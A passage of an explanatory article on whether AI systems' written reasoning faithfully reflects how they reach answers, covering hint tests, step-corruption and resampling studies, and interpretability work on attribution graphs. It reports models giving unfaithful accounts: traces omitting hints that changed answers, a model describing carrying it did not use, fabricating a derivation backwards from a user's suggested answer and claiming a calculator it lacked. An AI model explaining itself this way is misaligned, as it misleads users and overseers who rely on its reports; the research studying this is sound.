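# Explainability of AI-generated solutions: can a system explain its reasoning in terms humans can check?

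## What it means to explain an answer

An explanation of an AI system's answer is whatever the system, or a person studying it, offers when asked "why?". The field of explainable AI developed around systems that sort and score, such as programs that flag X-rays or refuse loans. Language models have since begun to produce proofs, calculations and discoveries that no person had found, often with a written explanation of why the result holds. How far anyone can rely on such an explanation depends on what it describes, which the request "explain your reasoning" does not specify.

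In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in code that a computer can check. No paper in ordinary language came with it, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By the next day volunteers had checked the code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof but were still looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas" in it.

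### Three questions in one request

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the term "suitcase words" for words into which people pack many different things whose relations they do not yet understand. "Explanation" is clearly one of them, according to Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues in *Explaining Explaining*. A person who asks for an explanation may want at least three different things. The first is the reasons why the answer is right, or its *justification*, which a reader can judge without knowing how anyone reached the answer. The second is a *process account*, which describes the facts, hints or shortcuts that led the model to give this answer. The third is to understand the idea well enough to use it again, and then a good reply depends on who is asking.

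A small example shows how these differ. Someone asks a model whether 8,633 is prime, and it replies that the number is composite because 8,633 = 89 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying 89 by 97 on paper. The two factors are a *certificate*, an object that lets a checker confirm an answer by a fixed procedure, and they fully justify the answer. But they don't show how the model found them. It may have divided by one prime after another, reaching 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt, or seen the product in its training data, or run a calculator program. Checking the multiplication also doesn't teach the reader how to tell whether another number, such as 8,051, is prime.

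A different reply would be more useful to that reader. The smallest square above 8,633 is 93² = 8,649. The difference is 16, which is 4², so 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4). This method goes back to Pierre de Fermat, and it also factors 8,051 on the first try, since 8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97. It is quick only when the two factors are close together, and a reader who sees why has learned both the method and its limits. However, a model could print these lines after recalling the factors from memory. Every line would still be true, but together they would be a false account of the model's process. The accurate account would be "I remembered it", which would neither prove the answer nor teach the reader anything.

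People disagree about whether language models can explain themselves partly because they mean different things by "explain". In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced its output. They call the account *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate in guiding the decision. It need not list every internal calculation; an idealised causal model is enough. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a different standard. It argues that human speakers have no access to the mechanism of their own brains either, and that people who ask "why?" want "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense".

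Whether an explanation should describe how the model reached its answer or only justify the answer depends on how conclusive the reasons are. If a model shows that a number is composite by giving two smaller factors, a reader can multiply them to check, even if the method that found them is strange or hidden. Most reasons outside mathematics are weaker. Arguing for one diagnosis over another means weighing considerations against each other, and if the model chose the diagnosis for other reasons and then gathered support for it, the reader gets a slanted selection even when each item is true. So in medicine or law, a reader needs an account of the process to judge how strongly the justification supports the answer.

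Researchers often treat the written steps as a substitute for both. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning in language models and estimated that in 21.7 per cent of them, a central claim depends on the steps being a true record of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, it was 14 of 35. These figures are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model's written explanation of a human decision can be faithful to the model's own computation and still miss what produced the decision.

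Nirenburg and colleagues argue that the way generative AI reaches its answers is unexplainable and will remain so, and they build agents on explicit stores of knowledge instead. Even if they are right, anyone can check the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, whatever system produced them. Their paper is more useful on what helps people understand an explanation. A doctor can tell a tired patient that the cause is an iron deficiency, that the tiredness would be less if the patient had kept taking the supplements, or that taking them regularly will bring more energy. Which version works depends on what the patient knows, cares about and can take in that day. The patient can follow any of these explanations but would need a blood test to check it. *Legibility*, how easily a reader can follow a text, therefore differs from *checkability*, how reliably a given checker can tell from an argument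 whether the answer is right.

Some philosophers tie justification more closely to understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs meet none of these requirements. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but as a definition of proof it makes it awkward to say that the Riemann hypothesis is settled while mathematicians have yet to learn most of what the proof could teach them.

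### What a model writes before it answers

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this for each token in the answer. If the user then asks "why did you say that?", the model generates its reply the same way, with the question added to the text. The reply may be accurate, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it describes how the network computed the original answer.

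Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to write a long series of reasoning steps before they answer. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the context a model receives, R for the trace, made up of sentences R₁ to Rₙ, and A for the answer that follows. Special markers show where the trace begins and ends. In a simple example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm writes that it needs the third side, that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that the sides add up to 30 cm.

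A model's reasoning trace affects its answer. Each token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Without a trace, it would have to get from question to answer within the fixed number of steps the network performs for each token. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting a piece of reasoning into the trace reliably changed the outputs of the models tested. But the trace is not a complete record, because much of the network's calculation for each token never appears as text. Researchers therefore have to test, case by case, whether a trace mentions the factors that mattered to the answer.

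The trace is loosely constrained largely because of how models are trained. In the common method, developers collect problems with known answers, the model attempts each one many times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of all the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed ones, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose one attempt at the triangle problem uses 13 for the hypotenuse throughout and ends at 30. Another writes 16 at one step, uses 13 at the next without comment, and also ends at 30. Barez and colleagues describe models making and silently correcting errors like this. Both attempts earn the same reward, as would a page of private shorthand that ended at 30.

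Training tends to favour sound steps in a model's reasoning trace, because models start out from human text and, over thousands of problems, sound steps reach right answers more often than unsound ones. But training favours any text that helps that particular model reach the answer. It preserves truth, completeness and clarity only as far as they help the model get there, or as far as developers reward them separately.

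### Finding an answer and checking one

Explanations would matter little if people could always check the answer directly. Sometimes they can, with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to find it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check.

The gap can be far wider. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number that had stood as a public challenge to code-breakers. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor working for thirty years. An ordinary computer can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second. As with 8,633, nobody could tell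 from the digits alone how the factors were found.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives another example. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and among three billion users the number of such groups has more than 2,000 digits. But if a model produces a list of 300 names, a checker has to look up only 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a quick way of finding them. It was still open in early December 2026, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

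Theorists call the party that produces an answer with its argument the *prover*, and the party that accepts or rejects it the *verifier*. The arrangement is useful because the verifier can be much weaker than the prover. It works even for long proofs once someone has written out every step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

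The advantage disappears when nobody knows of a certificate. If a model reports that Facebook contains *no* group of 300 mutual friends, no known kind of short certificate would, in general, prove it. If the model proposes the shortest route through a list of cities, adding up the length is easy, but the route doesn't show that there is no shorter one. People sometimes find certificates later. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt described short certificates for prime numbers, even though a prime has no factors to exhibit.

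A checker may also know too little. Checking a multiplication takes only arithmetic, but checking an argument in prose takes background knowledge at nearly every step, and a reader without it can't tell an unfamiliar truth from a plausible mistake. Some claims depend on facts that rereading can't supply, such as whether a molecule binds to its target. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that the code in a computer-checked proof may prove a different theorem from the one intended, so even there an informed reader has to check that the theorem is the right one.

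### Answers with no key

An explanation of an exam answer is a convenience, because the examiner can mark the answer against a key. The examiner can even count how often a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer. A new result has no key, so readers have to rely on the explanation to judge whether the result is correct. A model's record on solved problems helps somewhat, but the new problem differs from them in at least one respect, because people had tried to solve it and failed.

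The reader is also in a worse position than an examiner, who usually knows more than the candidate. Someone reading a new proof or a proposal for a drug may know less than the system about the step that matters. Good prose doesn't help them judge that step, because the text of a speaker who understands the matter and that of one who doesn't "can be identical as strings", according to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. The reader has to rely on checks from outside the text, each of which settles something different: a certificate or a formal proof, an expert who works through the argument again, an inspection of the model's internals, or an experiment.

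| Means of checking | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of written reasoning | That a particular hint or step changed the answer, and whether the trace mentioned it | That the answer is right, or that the trace leaves nothing out |
| Inspection of the model's internals | That certain internal features contributed to the answer | That the answer is right; so far, a complete account of the computation |
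| Computer-checked proof | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | That the statement means what the questioner meant, or that anyone understands why it holds |
| Refereeing | That competent readers followed the argument and found no error | That there is no error they missed |
| Training for checkability | That a given weaker checker judges the model's arguments more accurately than before | That any one argument is right, or that the gain carries over to harder problems |
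| Human judgement | That an explanation makes sense to its readers and changes what they decide | That it is true, since a fluent wrong argument also persuades |
| Experiment | That a prediction held under the conditions of the trial | That the reason offered for the prediction is the real one |

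## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model can give a correct argument that played no part in its answer. For example, it might recall the factors of 8,633 and then write out Fermat's factorization method. Reading the argument won't reveal this. To find out whether the written reasoning produced the answer, researchers have to change something, such as the question or one line of the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes too.

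### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions, which their triangle problem (legs of 5 and 12 cm, perimeter 30 cm) illustrates. *Causal relevance* means that each written step affects the answer. If someone replaces "the square root of 169 is 13" with a false statement and the model still answers 30, that step didn't affect the answer. *Causal dependence* means that the conclusion comes only from the written reasoning. If the question includes the false hint 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may violate this condition by working through Pythagoras's theorem as before, then answering 32 without mentioning the hint.

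*Completeness* means that the trace includes every cause that was critical to the answer. If the model reached its answer partly by recognising 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar triangle, a trace that gives only Pythagoras' theorem is incomplete. *Soundness* means that the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning, here those of arithmetic. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. An accurate record of an incorrect calculation would be faithful but unsound. Soundness is better seen as a test of the justification, and the other three conditions as tests of the account of the process.

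In the triangle example, the model writes the hypotenuse as 16 but then uses 13 without noting the correction. A reader who followed the written steps would get 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, not 30. The example breaks several conditions, because the 16 played no part in the answer, the trace omits the correction, and one of its steps is false. Barez and colleagues think the answer may still depend causally on the written reasoning, since working out a third side helped set up the sum.

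Many researchers rely on these conditions without testing them. Of the 1,000 papers in the survey by Barez and colleagues, 18.6 per cent build a method on the assumption that the trace is a true record, for example by reading it to diagnose a model's errors. Another 3.1 per cent base a safety argument on that assumption. The combined share did not fall between mid-2024 and mid-2025. It was 14 of 37 among papers on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 in law and finance, though these samples are small. An earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 such papers rather than 217, so the exact share depends on how one classifies them.

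### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then repeat the question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then calculate the acknowledgement rate, which is the share of such switches in which the trace mentions the hint.

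The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when the option there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The written explanations never mentioned the pattern. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic as roughly holding the written reasoning constant while the answer changes. If the answer changes while the reasoning stays the same, something other than the reasoning must be affecting it.

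Those models had not had the later training in long reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs.

| Model | Tested by | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
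|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 are a reason for caution about quoting a rate as a property of a model. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the grader may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Rates depend heavily on the choice of grader. Those in the table come from a judge model, which decided whether the trace depended on the hint. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, put DeepSeek-R1 at 94.8 per cent. For hints that cite a professor, the judge found acknowledgement in 53.9 per cent of cases and the keyword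 procedure in 97.3 per cent. A trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's own work, which may explain much of the gap.

Young found that model size explained almost none of the difference between models. The type of hint mattered more. By the judge's count, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5 per cent. Someone who reads only the final answer can also miss an influence that appears in the trace. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

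In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that 20.7 per cent of responses mentioned the hints. The rate was 2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates understate how often the models disclosed hints they used, because they include trials in which the model ignored the hint and had nothing to disclose. When Mehta told the models to look for hints, every response was counted as mentioning one, but so were 68.2 per cent of responses to questions without hints. The search matched the word "hint", so even "I see no hints" would count as a mention.

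Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a deeper objection: that the hint test confuses leaving a cause out with giving a false one. Every trace leaves out much of the network's calculation. To find out whether traces that omit the hint still do any work, they let a model write a trace *c* for the plain question *x* and a trace *c*ₕ for the question with the hint. They then measured

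indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. In both terms the model sees the question without the hint. If the probability is higher with *c*ₕ, the trace itself must have carried some of the hint's influence. For the professor hint it did so in all three of their small open models, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

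In the terms of Barez and colleagues, the answer depends on these traces, but the traces are incomplete because they leave out what shaped them. The missing cause may be what someone needs to know when deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this happened for one model on nearly 90 per cent of questions when it had 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but had left it out. However, the rate would also be about 90 per cent if each attempt independently had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads one trace. With two less conversational hints, extra attempts hardly raised this rate for the small models.

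Another reply is that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing a word, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its trace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost had to come from the clue. Anthropic had run a simpler version of this test for its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and had found unfaithful traces. METR's 131 clues included small puzzles, such as one in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and adding 4 to the original length gives the answer, 15.

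METR counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a trace passes when it multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, even if it says that the numbers came from a dream. METR also estimated how often the model could decode each clue without writing anything down. Among 21,272 traces for clues that the model could not decode that way, only three were plausibly unfaithful. But the models did not reliably mention the clue, even when it was hard, so the written steps did not always show where the calculation came from. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

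### Corrupting a step

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the trace itself, whereas hint tests alter the question. They cut the trace short, added mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In one case they deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that they found a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its trace more than both smaller and larger ones. But a model that can answer without the trace will score as unfaithful on this measure even if everything in the trace is true.

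Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed the most detailed version of this test. They start with a question the model has answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and make the model continue from there. In the triangle problem, this would mean changing the hypotenuse from 13 to 16 and cutting the trace there. The model may still answer 30 without mentioning the error, which Jia and Mu call *silent bypass*. It may write something like "wait, that should be 13" and then answer 30, which is *self-correction*. Or it may add 5, 12 and 16 and answer 33. This is *error propagation*, where the written step clearly affected the answer.

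The test used three small open models and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the error propagation rate, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
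| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, false steps led to false answers more often on harder questions. This happened much less often with the DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger model trained to reason, and its rates don't correspond closely to its accuracy.

The question sets are less comparable than they appear in the table, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the maths problems but mostly inserted false claims elsewhere. Their scoring also marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, Gemma's error propagation rate on that set fell from 44 to 24 per cent, still above MMLU at 15 per cent and GSM8K at zero. Comparisons within one format are more reliable. Across MMLU subjects, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in "global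 facts". When Jia and Mu changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, as they had in the school problems, the rate was 64.5 per cent.

Bypass doesn't prove that the original trace was false. A model may work out 13 internally, write 13, and then ignore a 16 that someone substitutes for it. As Jia and Mu say, their test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it describes the computation behind it. The test therefore covers causal relevance and dependence, but not completeness.

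A cruder test is to remove the trace and ask for the answer immediately. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried this with 100 GSM8K problems on newer commercial models. The immediate answer differed from the one given after reasoning in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures deserve little weight, because Claude's rose to 89 per cent when Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, and sampling more traces doesn't change how the model writes each one.

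### Resampling from each step

A corrupted step is something the model would never have written itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the trace as it is and measure how much each step changed the model's chance of ending up where it did. They cut the trace just before a step and let the model continue from there many times, usually 50. The share of continuations that reach the original final answer is *V*. They then cut the trace just after the step and do the same, which gives *Q*. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

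*A* = *Q* − *V*.

Two sentences in a model's solution to a geometry problem both read like routine self-checks, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In the first, the model wrote that the problem setup might contain an error and that it would check again. Continuations from before and after this step reached the final answer equally often, so the step's advantage, *A*, was zero. The second was "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This time there was a real error, a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52 to about 94 per cent. That is equivalent to 26 successes in 50 continuations before the step and 47 in 50 after it, so *A* was 0.42.

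Du and colleagues then asked whether a reader could find the steps that mattered from the text alone. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the traces of their main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2 per cent of steps were consequential. They had other language models rate every step and scored how well the ratings ranked the consequential steps highest. Even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score because the 50 samples are noisy, so they also estimated the best achievable score. The strongest untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of that on problems of the familiar kind.

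Special training helped the judges mainly where the answer was wrong. In traces with wrong answers, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were consequential, about the maximum possible given the noise. In traces with correct answers, the figure was 8 to 16 per cent, while a perfect judge could have reached about 72 per cent. These results come from small open models working on ordinary maths problems, so they don't show how well an expert would do with a frontier model's trace, but they suggest that the consequential steps in a correct solution are hard to identify from its text.

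A step's advantage also differs from its importance in the argument. If the model works out the square root of 169 correctly in every continuation, that step has zero advantage because the model would have got there anyway, but the argument still needs it. A reader needs the step to understand why the perimeter is 30, but can skip it when looking for what led the model to its answer.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test, adding a cue to moral questions on which people largely agreed that someone was in the wrong. The cue pointed to the opposite verdict. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58 per cent without the cue and only 15 per cent with it. In their example, the model was almost certain to give the cued answer from the first line, so nothing it wrote afterwards could make much difference. The hint test records only whether a trace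 mentions the cue, and their method adds a measure of whether the reasoning could still affect the answer.

### Predicting what the model will do

An account of how a model reached its answer should also help a reader predict the model's answer when the question changes, a property researchers call *simulatability*. To test this, a reader sees the model's answer and explanation, predicts its answer to an altered question, and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer.

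The model that copied the false sum of 32 cm wrote a trace that applies Pythagoras's theorem and then makes a slip in addition. A reader who believes the trace would predict the same slip without the hint, but the model would probably go back to answering 30 cm. Changing the legs to 9 and 40 cm tests whether the model really uses the theorem. If it does, it should find a third side of 41 cm and a perimeter of 90 cm.

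The test should compare readers' predictions with and without the explanation, because a reader who knows some geometry could predict that a competent model will answer 90 without seeing any explanation. The choice of altered questions also matters. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a trace can contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still not mention a planted hint. Such a trace would pass on every altered question except the one that removes the hint.

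*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), which, according to its subtitle, finds that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with poor results on hint tests, because an explanation can be right about most of what drives a model and still omit an odd influence that a researcher has planted.

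### Hard problems and new ones

There is good theoretical reason to expect traces to matter more on hard problems. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a network without a trace cannot solve certain problems whose chain of steps grows with the size of the input, because it performs only a fixed number of steps for each token. Emmons and colleagues (2025) reported that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well, which agrees with METR's result on hard clues. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to school problems did so less often.

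A written trace is probably more likely to have helped produce a new proof than an exam answer, but its words may not mean what they seem to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which specially trained models solved additional problems by writing rows of dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. A model may need the extra computation that writing a trace allows without needing what the sentences say. In these studies, "hard" also means hard for the model tested, such as multi-step arithmetic for a model with 9 billion parameters, and none of them tested a problem that no person had solved.

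Because of this dependence, a mistake in the trace is more likely to make the answer wrong when the problem is hard. On an easy problem, the model often reaches the right answer despite a false line. A reviewer who finds an error in the trace therefore has more reason to doubt the answer on a hard problem.

Resampling is the best of these tests to adapt to questions without an answer key, because it compares each continuation with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Du and colleagues expect it to be most informative on problems at the edge of a model's abilities, where one step can determine whether the model succeeds. But it takes a lot of computation, since sampling 50 continuations from each step of a 300-step trace would produce 15,000 continuations. Proofs are also harder to compare than numbers, because somebody would have to decide when two proofs count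 as the same.

Hint tests are the hardest to adapt, because the researcher must know the hidden cause. If a model found a new proof by adapting an obscure lemma from its training data, nobody would know to look for the lemma in the trace. A failed hint test proves that a trace is incomplete, but passing any number of them does not rule out omissions.

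## Comparing a model's account with its internal computation

Barez and colleagues use the term "latent shortcut" for cases where a model takes its answer from a memorised pattern but writes out a different, coherent method. The only detection method they list is looking inside the model. Anyone who runs a language model can record every number it computes, but finding out what those numbers mean is hard.

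### From activations to a graph

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. The neurons that produce these numbers often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations in terms of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

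Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They labelled features by reading the passages of text that activated them. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, builds a "replacement model" in which features stand in for the neurons that process information at each token. For each prompt, the replacement model copies the original model's pattern of *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. The researchers also add "error nodes" for whatever the features do not reproduce.

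They can then calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output up or down. An *attribution graph* shows these influences for one output token, with features as points and influences as arrows. The researchers remove the points and arrows that contribute little, and they group related features by hand.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

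The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. Some of these checks provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because the technique holds earlier layers at fixed values, so certain effects in those layers match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

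Other methods support the idea of an internal intermediate step. In studies that Pan and colleagues review, early layers identify the linking item (here, Texas) and later layers use it. But shortcuts are also common. In one of these studies, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed direct associations between the question and the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. On the approximate route, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other route, which deals only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

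When the user asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same approximate and last-digit features as before. The model's account is right that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of a carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted the network until it predicted sums correctly, and nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method.

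The last-digit feature was also active when no one had asked for a sum, such as when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore carries out a general step in addition, rather than only recalling one sum.

### Working backwards from a planted answer

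In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It had no calculator and could not work out this cosine directly. The user said they had done the problem by hand and got 4. The model then wrote a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4.

The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the attribution graph shows the model working backward from the suggested answer. Features for the suggested 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which produced the value the model gave as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a derivation that ended at the new one. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so a reader with a calculator could tell that 0.8 was wrong but not how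 the model got it.

On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the model's account matched the graph, which showed it computing the root of 64. It reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. In a third case, given the hard cosine and no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. The evidence for guessing is weaker than the evidence for working backwards, because a graph can miss a calculation that took place.

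A hint test could have shown that the suggested answer changed the model's answer. The graph also shows that the suggestion determined a particular line of the derivation, which the model presented as a calculation. However, the researchers had planted the suggestion and had a clear guess about what they would find. They say the experiment doesn't imitate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

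### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published diagrams simplify them further.

The method copies the attention pattern without explaining it, so the graph for the cosine problem doesn't show why the model used the suggested answer. The graphs also trace only active features, so they can't show why something didn't happen, such as why a model missed a counterexample to its own argument.

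Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a well-known early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If the same is true of large language models, researchers could study the network itself instead of a replacement model that introduces errors. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have much to learn about how millions of them combined to produce one answer.

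### Turning activations into text

Reading an attribution graph takes time and skill, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. The main problem is deciding what counts as a correct description.

One solution is to use cases where the answer is known. Researchers give a model a prompt with particular instructions, record its activations and train a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about them. *LatentQA* introduced a version of this approach, and later researchers called such decoders "activation oracles". False answers are easy to catch in these cases because the prompt contains the correct ones, but the decoder also has to generalise to computations where nobody knows the answer.

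Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards descriptions that make *ĥ* close to *h*. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

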